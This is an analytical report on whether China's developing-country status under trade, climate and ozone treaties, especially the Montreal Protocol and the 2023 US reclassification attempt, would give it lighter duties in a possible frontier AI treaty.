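# China's developing-country status and obligations on frontier AI

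## Developing-country status and frontier AI

Many international treaties place lighter duties on developing countries. A developing country may get more time to comply, a smaller commitment, or money from richer parties towards its costs. China has negotiated as a developing country for decades in trade, climate and ozone diplomacy. It is also the second power in frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. No binding treaty on frontier AI exists yet. If governments wrote one that followed these earlier treaties and accepted China's description of itself as a developing country, they would place lighter duties on the second power in the field.

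Two otherwise dissimilar sources both rank China second in AI. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a workshop paper on how states might wind down a treaty that restrains AI, assumes that China is the closest state to the United States, with models about seven months behind. A commentary by two Shanghai academics on the Chinese state news site ECNS (2026) cites an innovation index that ranks China as the world's second AI power, and presents China as the country that will put the Global South's demands on the agenda. Developing countries have won years of extra time in environmental agreements, so the same concession in an AI agreement could last longer than the entire American lead.

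### Four ways of deciding who is developing

International law has no single definition of a developing country. Farias (2024), in *Deciding which 'developing' country list to use*, compared seven frequently used lists, three of them from the United Nations. The lists contradict one another. *Beyond "dichotomania"* (2025), a paper from the French development agency AFD, opens with the oddity that a UN statistical standard counts Singapore as developing but not Ukraine, although Singapore has one of the highest levels of human development in the world. Using the term "developing country" in an AI treaty would therefore settle very little unless the treaty also included a way to decide which countries qualify. Existing regimes offer four ways to do this.

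The World Trade Organization (WTO) has no definition of a developing country. Members announce whether they are developed or developing, and other members can challenge a member's decision to use the provisions for developing countries. China announces that it is developing. *Who Are the Developing Countries in the WTO?* (Cui, 2008) analysed five methods of identifying developing members in trade law, including selection by the country that grants preferential treatment. Trading partners can therefore decline to treat a country as developing even if it calls itself that. The United States and other large developed members are unwilling to grant special rights to China, India and Brazil, according to The Loop's *The unmaking of developing countries' special rights in global trade politics*.

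Climate treaties have assigned obligations to countries listed by name. The International Court of Justice reviewed these lists in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) of 1992 obliges the countries in its Annex II to support developing parties with money and technology. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets for the European Union and 37 developed states and economies in transition to cut emissions by an average of 5 per cent below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. China appears on neither list. A list leaves no doubt about which countries it covers, but it goes out of date, and the UNFCCC's annexes still sort countries roughly as they stood in 1992.

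Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, a developing country qualifies for later deadlines if it consumes less than 0.3 kilograms of certain ozone-depleting chemicals per person per year. China qualified. Unlike self-declaration, lists of named countries or income classes, this test measures the activity that the treaty regulates.

Every July the World Bank places economies in four groups, from low to high income, according to gross national income (GNI) per person in the previous year. The groups help decide which countries can get cheap loans, according to the World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026). China is in the upper-middle-income group, just below the high-income line. Its GNI per person in 2025 was $14,230 and the line was $14,375, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Why China Doesn't Want to Join the Ranks of the World's Developed Countries*. The line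 for 2026 will probably rise to $14,554. China would need growth of 2.3 per cent to cross it, which is well below its usual rate. The bank will publish the result in July 2027.

The bank does not use the words "developed" and "developing", so the crossing would not by itself change China's standing anywhere else. But under a treaty that used the bank's classes, China would change groups overnight even if nothing in its AI laboratories had changed. Revised statistics can also move a country into a higher class. In the 2026 round, Jordan moved up largely because its statisticians found that its economy was nearly 10 per cent bigger than they had thought, and Togo because a census lowered its population estimate by 11.7 per cent.

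### Identity, category and benefits

Arguments over whether China "is" a developing country tend to run together an identity, a legal category and a set of benefits.

Developing-country identity is a political claim about where a country belongs. Xi Jinping told a UN event in 2024 that "China will always be a member of the Global South and the developing world", a claim that no income figure could refute. The foreign ministry calls China "the world's largest developing country", a phrase that appears regularly in official statements, according to NDTV Profit's *China Is About To Get A 'High-Income' Economy Tag*.

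The category is narrower and refers to a country's standing under one treaty or organisation. Each regime decides this standing in its own way, so a country can hold different standings at once. The benefits are whatever that regime's rules give to countries in the category. In the WTO, they are called special and differential treatment (SDT) and take the form of longer deadlines, lighter commitments, or assistance.

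A country can keep its formal classification while giving up or losing benefits associated with it. China has kept its developing-country status at the WTO but since 2025 no longer claims special and differential treatment (SDT) in new negotiations, as Lenk, a trade adviser at Sweden's National Board of Trade, explains in *China renounces special and differential treatment as a developing country*. The World Bank has kept China in the same income class since 2010, but its annual lending to China fell from $2.4 billion in 2017 to $750 million in 2025, and it plans to phase out the loans by 2031.

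Climate finance shows why Beijing might defend its developing-country status even where it is willing to spend money. At the 2024 UN climate conference in Baku, governments set a goal of $300 billion a year by 2035, which developed countries must fund. As a developing country, China has no obligation to contribute. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the conference that China had provided and mobilised more than $24.5 billion for other developing countries since 2016, stressing that it had done so voluntarily. The equivalent in AI would be for China to test its models and report incidents voluntarily while refusing a treaty duty to do either.

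China's identity as a developing country has some basis in its incomes. In 2025 the median disposable income was 51,115 yuan per person in cities and 20,711 yuan in the countryside, and the poorest fifth of the population lived on less than about $120 a month. These figures are relevant to how much China should pay into a climate fund, but they are weak evidence about whether a leading Chinese laboratory can test a model before releasing it, which is the kind of capacity that frontier AI obligations would depend on.

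### Common but differentiated responsibilities

Environmental treaties justify unequal duties by the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR). All states share a duty, but how much each owes depends on its contribution to the problem and its capacity to deal with it. In its 2025 opinion, the International Court of Justice tied contribution to a state's historical and current share of cumulative greenhouse gas emissions, and capacity to its current capabilities and national circumstances, including its economic and social development.

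When governments signed the UNFCCC in 1992, the two grounds applied to much the same countries, since the industrialised states had emitted most and had the most capacity to act. The two groups now overlap less. By the figures the Court cites, about 42 per cent of all human emissions between the start of industrialisation and 2019 came after 1990. The Court therefore described a spectrum, with the most developed states, which have large past emissions and large means, at one end and the least developed at the other. In between are states that have progressed considerably since 1992, some of which now emit a great deal and have the capacity to act. The Court added that a state's status as developed or developing "is not static" and depends on an assessment of its current circumstances.

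The Court did not apply any of this to China by name. Foster does in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, arguing that the spectrum leaves clear scope for a state's obligations to grow and that China, with its rising emissions and capacity, is the obvious case. Judge Xue Hanqin, the Court's Chinese member, disagreed with her colleagues about the spectrum, which in her view distorts the foundational structure of the climate treaties.

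The Global Observatory's *Whose Responsibility?* (2026) makes a different complaint, arguing that the Court acknowledged historical responsibility but gave present capability more practical weight. The choice between these grounds affects bargaining. The Like-Minded Developing Countries, a negotiating bloc that includes China, invoke historical responsibility to keep pressure on richer states, which invoke present capability to press other major emitters. Governments seem to prefer whichever ground places the smaller burden on them.

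The two grounds for assigning obligations, contribution to the risk and capacity to address it, overlap more in frontier AI than in climate. Any risk from frontier models originates with the organisations that train them, and those organisations also hold much of the capacity to test and secure the models. China also cannot point to a long history of foreign emissions, as it can in climate. On either ground, its obligations would probably be nearly as great as those of the United States. Beijing could still argue, with some justification, that the United States creates more of the risk because it leads the field, or that American restrictions on chip exports limit China's capacity.

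CBDR would not apply to AI automatically. The Court treated it as a guide to interpreting environmental law and held that it creates no new obligations. An AI treaty would have to include it explicitly, and could use one ground without the other.

### Frontier obligations

Frontier obligations are duties aimed at the development of frontier AI. The ones under discussion include:

- reporting large training runs, for instance those above a set amount of computing power (compute);
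- testing models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon;
- securing models against theft, above all their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model;
- reporting serious incidents to other governments or to a common body;
- keeping within limits, such as a ceiling on the compute that goes into training one model.

Limits would be the hardest of these to differentiate. Finke's working example is a ceiling on training compute that the signatories raise in steps as conditions are met. AI would keep improving under such a ceiling, because better data and algorithms also raise performance. In the scenario, China and the NATO members are signatories, and only states with much less capability remain outside. The scenario also assumes that no signatory can switch off another's AI development, so the main reason to comply is that a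 violation would damage a state's reputation.

A bargain of that kind is fragile. Finke's representative case for withdrawal is a state outside the treaty that was far behind and then acquires enough chips to train a model at the ceiling. Finke recommends letting signatories leave on four months' notice so that they can stay ahead of such a state. Finke is writing about non-signatories, but a signatory with a higher ceiling, or with several years' grace before the ceiling applied to it, would worry the others in much the same way. If that signatory started only seven months behind, they would worry at once.

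Very few developing countries train frontier models, so lightening frontier obligations for the whole group would in practice mostly benefit China. The ECNS commentary maintains that for most of the Global South AI "is not primarily a risk to be contained", and lists affordable computing power, open-source models and trained people among these countries' needs. World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2025), a report led by experts from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge, identifies gaps in development, governance capacity and priorities as obstacles to cooperation on AI safety. A treaty could address the demand for access through funding and training without changing the frontier obligations.

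As of October 2026, no binding international instrument imposes frontier AI obligations on anyone, so all of this concerns a possible agreement. The only binding treaty on AI is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, which opened for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that the convention addresses AI systems in general and not the capabilities of general-purpose models. Eight of the jurisdictions studied had negotiated or signed it, but none had taken on a duty directed at such models by doing so. In July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. According to the ECNS commentary, its mandate is to coordinate a global governance framework and build capacity in the Global South. Evidence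 of how a frontier treaty might classify China therefore has to come from treaties that have already classified it.

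## China's terms under the Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol originally covered two groups of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from the sun's ultraviolet radiation. Manufacturers used one group, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam, and the other, halons, in fire extinguishers. China joined in 1991 on the terms for developing countries. It still had those terms in 1996, by which time it produced and consumed more ozone-depleting chemicals than any other country.

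### The test in Article 5

Countries that qualify for the special terms in Article 5 of the Protocol are called Article 5 parties. *Article 5*, published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that administers the treaty, sets two conditions. First, a country must be a developing country, and the parties decided at their first meeting, in Helsinki in 1989, which countries counted as developing. Second, it must stay under the limit of 0.3 kilograms per person for the substances in Annex A, which are five CFCs and the halons.

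Consumption here means production plus imports minus exports. The treaty weights each chemical by how much ozone it destroys compared with CFC-11, so a tonne of halon 1211 counts as three tonnes. All the tonnages below use this weighting.

A country could meet the consumption condition on the day it joined or at any time until 1 January 1999. It could then delay the control measures by ten years "in order to meet its basic domestic needs". During the delay, its consumption could not exceed 0.3 kilograms per person. Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2A*, developed countries could produce up to 10 per cent more than their frozen level to supply Article 5 parties. Developing countries therefore kept a supply of CFCs as well as the right to use them.

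The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Annex A* gives these timetables for CFCs:

| Step | Developed countries | Article 5 parties |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1986 | Average of 1995–97 |
| Freeze at baseline | July 1989 | July 1999 |
| 50 per cent cut | – | January 2005 |
| 75 per cent cut | January 1994 | – |
| 85 per cent cut | – | January 2007 |
| Complete phase-out, with possible exemptions for essential uses | January 1996 | January 2010 |

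Developing countries had to freeze their CFC use ten years after developed countries and end it fourteen years after them. Article 5 bases the ten-year delay on the schedule that the parties adopted in London in 1990, which would have ended CFC use in developed countries in 2000. Developed countries later moved their own deadline up to 1996, but the deadline for developing countries stayed at 2010, so the grace period grew by four years without a vote to extend it.

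The choice of baseline also helped countries whose consumption was growing. UN figures in IndexMundi's *Consumption of ozone-depleting CFCs in ODP metric tons* show China's CFC consumption rising from 41,829 tonnes in 1990 to 75,291 tonnes in 1995. Its average for 1995 to 1997 was about 57,800 tonnes, almost twice the 29,237 tonnes recorded for 1986 in data that the UNEP Ozone Secretariat prepared for the parties' 1999 meeting. China would therefore start its cuts from a much higher level than if it had used 1986, the developed countries' baseline year. An AI treaty that based its compute baseline on future years would similarly reward countries for building data centres before then.

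### How a per-person limit treated China

China had about 1.15 billion people in 1990, so it could consume about 345,000 tonnes of Annex A chemicals a year before reaching the limit of 0.3 kilograms per person.

The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *The Reporting of Data by the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1993) puts China's consumption at 45,050 tonnes in 1989, or about 0.04 kilograms per person. China could have increased its consumption more than sevenfold and stayed within the limit.

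The countries that reported data for 1989 consumed about 1.15 million tonnes in total. China accounted for 4 per cent of this, but it could have consumed the equivalent of 30 per cent and still qualified for lighter treatment. That is almost as much as the 363,237 tonnes that the United States, the largest consumer, used.

Small countries could exceed the per-person limit even when their total consumption was low. Singapore, which the Protocol also counted as developing, consumed 1,491 tonnes in 1989, about a thirtieth of China's total. This was 0.56 kilograms per person, so Singapore had to follow the developed countries' timetable. In 1993 Brunei, South Korea, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were in the same position.

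There was a good argument for counting per person. The average American accounted for 1.46 kilograms of these chemicals in 1989, more than 35 times as much as the average person in China, and a limit based on national totals would have ignored that difference. But damage to the ozone layer depends on the total amount in the atmosphere, regardless of how many people benefit from the chemicals.

The gap between the two measures grew much wider in the 1990s as developed countries stopped using CFCs and halons. In 1997 China consumed 86,807 tonnes, about 41 per cent of the total parties reported, but this was only 0.07 kilograms per person, less than a quarter of the limit. If all Article 5 parties had consumed 0.3 kilograms per person that year, their total would have been about 1.3 million tonnes, slightly more than the whole world consumed in 1986. A per-person limit on AI compute would have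 the same weakness if the danger came from the largest training runs.

In 1993 the Secretariat also provisionally treated 40 developing countries as Article 5 parties because they had supplied incomplete data or none. Bahrain and Malta joined the group when new data put them below 0.3 kilograms. Article 5 has no income test or expiry date, so China's economic growth could not end its eligibility. The United States tried to have China reclassified in 2023.

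### Why China stayed out in 1987 and joined in 1991

The 1987 treaty gave developing countries extra time but no specific promise of money. *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Zhao and Ortolano, 2003) uses interviews with Chinese officials to reconstruct Beijing's response.

The State Planning Commission opposed joining the Protocol because it thought China lacked the money and technology to replace ozone-depleting chemicals and feared the treaty would slow economic growth. The Ministry of Chemical Industry worried about the factories that made these chemicals, most of which were new. The Ministry of Light Industry, which supervised refrigerator makers, wanted to join because the treaty's trade restrictions threatened their exports. The ministries eventually agreed that China would not sign until the treaty guaranteed financial and technical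 help.

China had the leverage to hold out because it was the largest producer and consumer of these chemicals in the developing world, and its consumption could grow quickly. A treaty without China might have failed to protect the ozone layer even if every developed country complied. China and India lobbied together for an international fund, and Chinese delegates proposed one at the Helsinki meeting. They argued that developed countries had caused most of the damage and should bear most of the cost, and that developing countries had to deal with poverty and disease first. These arguments, based on contribution and capacity, are the two grounds of common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR).

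Developed countries accepted the main demand in London in June 1990. The preamble of the 1987 *Montreal Protocol* had referred to developing countries' needs "for these substances". The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *The London Amendment* (1990) replaced that phrase with a reference to additional financial resources and access to technology. The parties no longer treated continued access to CFCs as developing countries' main need.

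The amendment created the Multilateral Fund, which pays the agreed incremental costs of Article 5 parties. An incremental cost is the extra amount a country spends by phasing out a chemical instead of continuing to use it. Developed countries finance the Fund according to the UN scale of assessments, and this money must come on top of their other financial transfers. Every party must also take "every practicable step" to ensure the transfer of the best available substitutes on fair and favourable terms.

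The amendment made compliance partly conditional on this help. Under Article 5, a developing country's ability to carry out its obligations "will depend upon" the finance and technology it receives. If the help is inadequate, the country can notify the Secretariat that it cannot comply. The other parties must then consider the case at their next meeting, and nobody can start non-compliance proceedings against the country in the meantime.

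Developing countries also gained more control over future decisions. Under the original rules, the parties could adjust the control measures only if the countries voting in favour represented at least half of total consumption. This gave the United States and other large consumers most of the power. The London Amendment instead required separate majorities among Article 5 parties and among the other parties, so either group could block a change. China, with 4 per cent of reported consumption in 1989, became the biggest consumer among the Article 5 parties.

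Staying out also meant facing growing trade restrictions. Parties had to stop importing Annex A chemicals from non-parties in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993, unless the non-party could show that it complied with the treaty anyway. Imports made up 40 per cent of China's CFC consumption in 1991, so the export ban would have cut off much of its supply.

China ratified the London Amendment in June 1991. Zhao and Ortolano regard the Multilateral Fund as the main reason. The timing supports them, since China had made financial help a condition of joining and joined a year after getting it, but the trade measures also gave China a reason to join. An AI treaty that offered China money without penalizing it for staying out would include only one of these two incentives.

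### Paying for compliance

At first the Fund approved grants for one project at a time. The Chinese office that handled applications had little experience, and factories did not know how to write proposals. The environmental agency in Beijing also kept local environmental bureaus out of the process, even though these bureaus normally enforced its rules. In 1996 China exceeded its own voluntary targets for ozone-depleting substances by 94 per cent in production and 65 per cent in consumption.

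In 1995 the Fund's secretariat introduced funding for whole sectors of industry, and China began to use it for halons in 1998. The Fund's Executive Committee approved a plan to phase out a chemical across the sector and committed to paying the total incremental cost. China received the money year by year if it met the plan's annual targets.

The Chinese government distributed the money for phasing out halons through an auction. Each factory offered to close all or part of its production at a price per kilogram, and the government accepted the cheapest offers until that year's money ran out. It also gave CFC producers quotas that shrank each year, which they could sell to one another or back to the government. As a result, the government no longer had to estimate every factory's costs itself.

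Zhao (2005), in *Implementing International Environmental Treaties in Developing Countries*, found that sector funding did much more than the earlier project grants to change the behaviour of government and industry. This is plausible, but at about the same time, in 1997, China also gave local environmental bureaus responsibility for collecting data and enforcing the phase-out. The improvement after 1997 could owe as much to better enforcement as to sector funding.

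*The Kigali Amendment's and China's Critical Roles in Evolving the Montreal Protocol* (Sun and Ferris, 2018) describes a plan from April 2013 to phase out China's hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), the chemicals that replaced many CFCs, over 17 years at a total cost of $385 million, or about $23 million a year. The Fund's total budget for 2015 to 2017 was $507.5 million, or about $169 million a year. If the Fund bore the whole cost of the plan, it would spend about an eighth of a budget that size on this one programme in China.

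China paid close attention to whether funding would continue. It said in 1996 that it would meet its obligations if it received sufficient funds and the necessary technology. Officials also wanted to phase out the chemicals well before the deadlines, partly because they feared that donors would lose interest. In December 1994 the Fund was nearly $10 million short of what it needed for eligible projects, and that year China offered to take its money later so that other countries could receive theirs.

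Paying for compliance would be harder in frontier AI. A fund could cover the cost of testing a model or securing a data centre, much as the Multilateral Fund paid to convert factories. But the incremental cost of limiting how powerful a model may be would include the economic and military advantages a country gives up, and governments would struggle to agree on a price for those. Zhao and Ortolano note that even climate obligations would cost China far more than the ozone treaty, which had a modest effect on its economy.

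### China's record on its deadlines

China met its first binding deadlines. Zhao (2005) found that it satisfied the procedural requirements, met the 1999 freeze and made progress towards the 50 per cent cut due in 2005. Zhao and Ortolano put CFC consumption in 1999 at about 17 per cent below the freeze level, while the UN series implies 26 per cent. The exact margin is uncertain, but China complied on either figure. Halon production and consumption were both about 44 per cent below their baselines in 1999, three years before the halon freeze took effect.

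By 2004 China had cut its CFC consumption to 17,903 tonnes, 69 per cent below the baseline. The Protocol required a 50 per cent cut by January 2005. In June 2007 China moved to ban CFC production and told companies to demolish their equipment by 15 August, according to Mongabay's *China to ban ozone-depleting CFCs* (2007). This was about two and a half years before China's January 2010 deadline under the Protocol.

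China was slower to accept controls on other chemicals. In mid-2001, ten years after joining, it had not ratified any of the four packages of amendments that followed London, mainly because of methyl bromide, a pesticide that Chinese farmers used widely. The environmental agency wanted to ratify the first package, but the Ministry of Agriculture and the state tobacco monopoly objected. China needed foreign help to test alternatives before it decided, but could get little help without ratifying. Developing-country status and access to the Fund did not quickly overcome opposition from industries that lacked a good substitute.

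The parties set separate schedules for newer chemicals instead of a standard ten-year delay. Article 5 parties froze their HCFC consumption in 2013 and must end it by 2030, apart from a small allowance for uses such as servicing existing equipment. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 followed a US–China understanding in 2013. It covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do little harm to the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Developed countries had to begin cutting HFCs by 2019.

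The Kigali Amendment also divided developing countries into two groups for the first time, and China is in the group with the earlier timetable. It had to freeze its HFCs in 2024 and must cut them by 10 per cent in 2029 and by 80 per cent in 2045. The other group does not have to freeze theirs until 2028. This grouping let governments place earlier duties on China than on some other developing countries without challenging its developing-country status.

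### The CFC-11 emissions

CFC-11, a gas used in making insulating foam, was among the chemicals that every country was supposed to have phased out by 2010. Monitoring stations later detected unexpected emissions of it, and researchers traced part of the increase to eastern China. Researchers can estimate how much of a gas a region is releasing by combining the stations' air measurements with models of the winds, so they do not need access to the factories or permission from the government.

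The discovery that several companies might be responsible for the emissions put China under international pressure in 2018, as Feng reported in *Ozone-depleting substances test China's commitment to global treaty*. The parties discussed the emissions in Vienna in July and called for urgent action. On 5 August, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in London took the unusual step of writing to the Guardian to say that China was determined to find and stop any illegal production. The emissions later fell, and the exposure probably contributed because it gave Beijing a strong reason to look for the producers.

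National reports would probably not have revealed the problem. A factory that makes a banned chemical has reason to hide it from its own government, so China could have reported all the production it knew about and still given the wrong total. Local bureaus had begun inspecting companies in 1997 to check their reports, but inspectors can check only the factories they know about. The foam industry was especially hard to supervise because in the 1990s it included more than 1,000 small manufacturers that received nothing from the Fund, many of which did not know they had to reduce their use of CFCs.

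China's official data had been unreliable before. The Secretariat's 1993 report puts China's Annex A consumption in 1986 at 31,668 tonnes, but the data prepared for the 1999 meeting put it at 46,553 tonnes, 47% more. Until 1997 the environmental agency relied on figures from industrial ministries, which had an incentive to overstate consumption because higher figures could bring more money from the Fund. Any overstatement for 1995 or 1996 would also have raised the baseline for China's later cuts.

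Some developed countries also reported poorly. In 1993 the Secretariat named Italy, Belarus and Ukraine for consistently failing to report. Independent measurements are useful in all these cases because they do not depend on a government's honesty or on how well it knows its own industry.

Atmospheric measurements can trace a gas to a region, but the Chinese authorities still had to find the factories and close them. The method also works only if the gas escapes into air that crosses borders. Training an AI model releases nothing comparable, so an AI treaty would need another way to detect activity that a government had failed to report.

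## The 2023 attempt to reclassify China

In 2023, the United States proposed that China should count as a developed country under the Montreal Protocol. No party to the treaty had previously tried to change another party's status. The proposal got no further than an argument over the meeting's agenda.

### The Senate's condition

The proposal began in the US Senate, which must approve treaties by a two-thirds majority. On 21 September 2022, it voted 69 to 27 to approve the Kigali Amendment, the 2016 agreement to cut HFCs. The same day, senators voted 96 to 0 for a condition requiring the State Department to request China's reclassification as a developed country. Republicans Dan Sullivan of Alaska and Mike Lee of Utah had proposed the condition. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an advocacy group that organised letters against the amendment, cites the Senate's records for both votes in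 *Forcing the UN's Hand on China* (2024).

The 69 votes were five more than the amendment needed. The condition may have won over some doubtful senators, but it was also easy to support, because it only required the State Department to ask for China to be reclassified.

According to the trade news site Cooling Post, Sullivan argued that China had the world's second-largest economy and one of its biggest militaries but kept claiming benefits meant for "truly developing countries". He objected to the extra time China got under the amendment and to China's access to the Multilateral Fund. In a letter to the Senate, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and its allies also objected that Chinese manufacturers could go on using cheap HFCs for years after American companies had switched to more expensive substitutes.

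The State Department was less worried. John Thompson, a deputy assistant secretary, told senators in April 2022 that he did not think China's status gave it much of a competitive advantage, because American-made substitutes would soon make HFCs obsolete. The Competitive Enterprise Institute replied that China would not defend its status so firmly if it were worth so little. But China had reasons unrelated to refrigerants to defend it, since a concession on ozone could weaken its position in climate talks, where the institute itself says the economic stakes are far higher.

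Congress later extended the request to other treaties, including the UNFCCC, in the defence act for 2024, which President Biden signed on 22 December 2023. No UN office can reclassify a country under every treaty, so American diplomats would have to raise the matter under each treaty's own rules. The institute nonetheless describes the request as asking the UN to change China's status.

The institute expected such requests to achieve very little. It preferred a bill from Senator John Barrasso that would have withheld American money from the Multilateral Fund and the UNFCCC until China no longer counted as a developing country.

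### The dispute in Nairobi

The 35th Meeting of the Parties opened in Nairobi on 23 October 2023. The United States wanted the parties to consider a draft decision on China under item 22 of the provisional agenda, "Reclassification of developing countries". China asked the parties to delete the item.

UNEP's *Report of the Thirty-Fifth Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2023) is the official record of the argument. China complained that the United States had not consulted the other parties. It also relied on a 1992 decision in which the parties had noted a recommendation to consider "applications by Parties for classification as developing countries" individually rather than set criteria for future classification. China said that every change proposed since then had come from the country concerned, and that a proposal from any other country violated state sovereignty.

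The United States answered that it had followed the rules of procedure, because Rule 9 required the provisional agenda to include any item that a party proposed before the secretariat circulated the agenda. It argued that deleting an item because some parties disliked its content would set a bad precedent. The American delegate read the 1992 decision as support for considering countries case by case, and pointed out that earlier meetings had reclassified parties.

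Neither side's legal argument was conclusive. Rule 9 put the item on the provisional agenda, but the parties still had to adopt that agenda, and China could object. The 1992 decision deals with countries that want to join the developing group. One delegate argued that it therefore offers no procedure for removing a country, but it does not forbid removal either.

In the *Daily report for 23 October 2023* (2023) from the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a news service that covers UN environmental talks, most of the named speakers sided with China. Russia, Brazil and Guinea-Bissau said only a state itself should propose its reclassification. Venezuela also appealed to sovereignty, and Cuba warned of a bad precedent. Kuwait wanted the parties to consider more than economic growth. Bahrain said past decisions had always been based on countries' consumption of the chemicals, in line with Article 5.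 The Gambia dismissed the proposal as "trivial politicking".

Australia and Canada supported keeping the item on the agenda because the United States had submitted it correctly. Japan said that the treaty's financial mechanism should take account of changes in countries' economic standing. According to the bulletin, none of the three said that the treaty should classify China as a developed country.

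Ralph Brieskorn of the Netherlands, who co-chaired the session, proposed a compromise. The item would stay on the agenda in square brackets, which in UN documents mark text that governments have not agreed on. A footnote would describe it as a pending issue for informal consultation during the meeting. The parties accepted this. The United States had made the request that the Senate demanded, and China had avoided a formal debate about its status.

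The parties never returned to the matter in plenary. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Conference room papers (CRPs)* (2023) lists 21 papers for the meeting, most of them draft decisions, and none concerns reclassification. The item was still pending when the meeting closed early on 28 October. Most delegates believed that "we will not discuss it for a long time", according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 22–27 October 2023* (2023).

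### The argument from changed circumstances

The parties were fighting over the agenda and did not examine a serious argument for reclassifying China. When they listed the developing countries in 1989, China accounted for 4 per cent of reported consumption. By 2023, the American delegate said, China had the world's second-largest economy, was the largest producer and consumer of the substances the treaty controls, and had world-leading companies in the industries that use them.

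These facts cover both contribution and capacity, the two grounds for common but differentiated responsibilities. The point about companies is especially strong because a country whose manufacturers lead the field has much less need of the money and technology that developing countries won in 1990.

The Multilateral Fund's fixed three-year budgets add to the American case, because money for China can leave less for poorer countries. One delegate who supported discussing the item noted how much countries' economic standings had changed in the 30 years since governments set up the Fund.

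If only the country concerned can propose a change, a list from 1989 could last indefinitely, because a country that gains from its status has little reason to give it up. The International Court of Justice said in 2025 that a state's status "is not static", which supports the American view in principle, although the Court was interpreting climate treaties.

China replied that developing-country status under the Protocol was based on historical responsibility, and that developing countries had emitted far less than developed countries, both in total and per person. It added that a few economic indicators could not determine a country's status and that a large gap remained between China and the developed world.

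Average incomes support China's last point. Its historical argument is weaker for HFCs, the chemicals that started the dispute, because responsibility for past ozone depletion has little bearing on who should cut a greenhouse gas first.

### Why the proposal stalled

The United States could not use the consumption test in Article 5 to reclassify China. China had easily passed the test before it closed in 1999, and its current use of newer chemicals such as HFCs, however large, does not affect the result.

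That left the other condition in Article 5, that a party must be a developing country, a term the treaty does not define. The United States therefore had to persuade the parties to judge China by its wealth and industrial strength, without any agreed measure of either.

Before the consumption test closed, a country's terms could change without self-nomination. By 1993 the test had put Kuwait and South Korea on the developed countries' timetable, and no other government had to argue that they were too rich for special treatment. After it closed, a government challenging a country's status had to name that country and win the other parties' agreement. An AI treaty could avoid this by setting a numerical threshold and applying it to new data every year.

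Other developing countries also feared for their own status. One delegate told the meeting that the proposal threatened developing countries as a whole and that many of them might be next. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin noted that the proposal had implications for many states whose economies had improved vastly since they became Article 5 parties.

Kuwait shows why this fear was reasonable. Its income per person is much higher than China's, but by 2023 it was an Article 5 party. The Nairobi meeting endorsed it as one of seven countries to represent that group on the Fund's Executive Committee. If the parties had started classifying countries by average income, Kuwait would have had more to lose than China.

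By naming only China, the United States made the proposal look like an attack on a rival. A general rule based on income per person would have been more consistent, but it would have made every rich Article 5 party an opponent and might not have covered China, which the World Bank still places below its high-income line. A rule based on the size of a country's economy or industry would have covered China, but it would also have put large, poorer countries such as India at risk of reclassification.

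The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that some delegates called the subject a "dangerous discussion" because it could affect negotiations beyond the ozone treaty that also use common but differentiated responsibilities. A government with little interest in refrigerants could still oppose the proposal to protect its position on climate.

The attempt also came at a bad time. The HFC freeze for China and most other developing countries was only months away, and China warned that any disruption could make it harder for those countries to comply. Full reclassification would have put China under the limits for developed countries, which had to bring their HFCs 40 per cent below their baseline in 2024, when China only had to stop its own from growing. China would also have lost its right to grants and become a contributor to the Fund.

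### Money for HFCs

Despite the dispute, the parties approved a record budget of $965 million for the Multilateral Fund for 2024 to 2026 on the last day of the meeting, most of it for carrying out the Kigali Amendment. This is only weak evidence against China's warning that the proposal would damage cooperation, since the parties had already put the proposal aside.

New contributions make up $525.6 million of the budget, or $175.2 million a year. The rest comes from interest and money available from the previous three years. The Competitive Enterprise Institute expected the United States to provide about 20 per cent of the budget. Twenty per cent of the new contributions is roughly $35 million a year, and that covers all the developing countries the Fund supports, so any grants to China would directly cost American taxpayers less than that.

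The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's summary of the budget decision includes no exclusion or lower ceiling for China. But Article 5 parties do not have to apply for the grants their status entitles them to, so China could give up money for HFCs without a vote or a change in its classification.

It is unclear whether China has applied for or received money to help it comply with the Kigali Amendment. In their letter to the Senate, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and its allies predicted that China would receive millions of dollars because it was eligible, but eligibility does not show that it has done either. The $385 million plan from 2013 was for HCFCs, so it does not settle the question.

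A waiver would answer Sullivan's complaint that American money was helping China comply, but not his other complaint, because China would keep its later deadlines.

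## Self-declared status at the WTO

In 2025, China decided to stop asking for new developing-country benefits at the World Trade Organization (WTO). It could do this without anyone else's agreement, whereas the American proposal in Nairobi had required the agreement of the other parties.

### What a developing member gets

WTO members declare their own developing-country status, and only the least developed countries have to meet UN criteria. More than three-quarters of members can therefore use special and differential treatment (SDT), according to a British paper quoted in the United States' *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026).

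The WTO secretariat has counted 157 special and differential treatment (SDT) provisions in WTO agreements. These include longer deadlines, lighter commitments and assistance for developing members, as well as measures to increase their trading opportunities.

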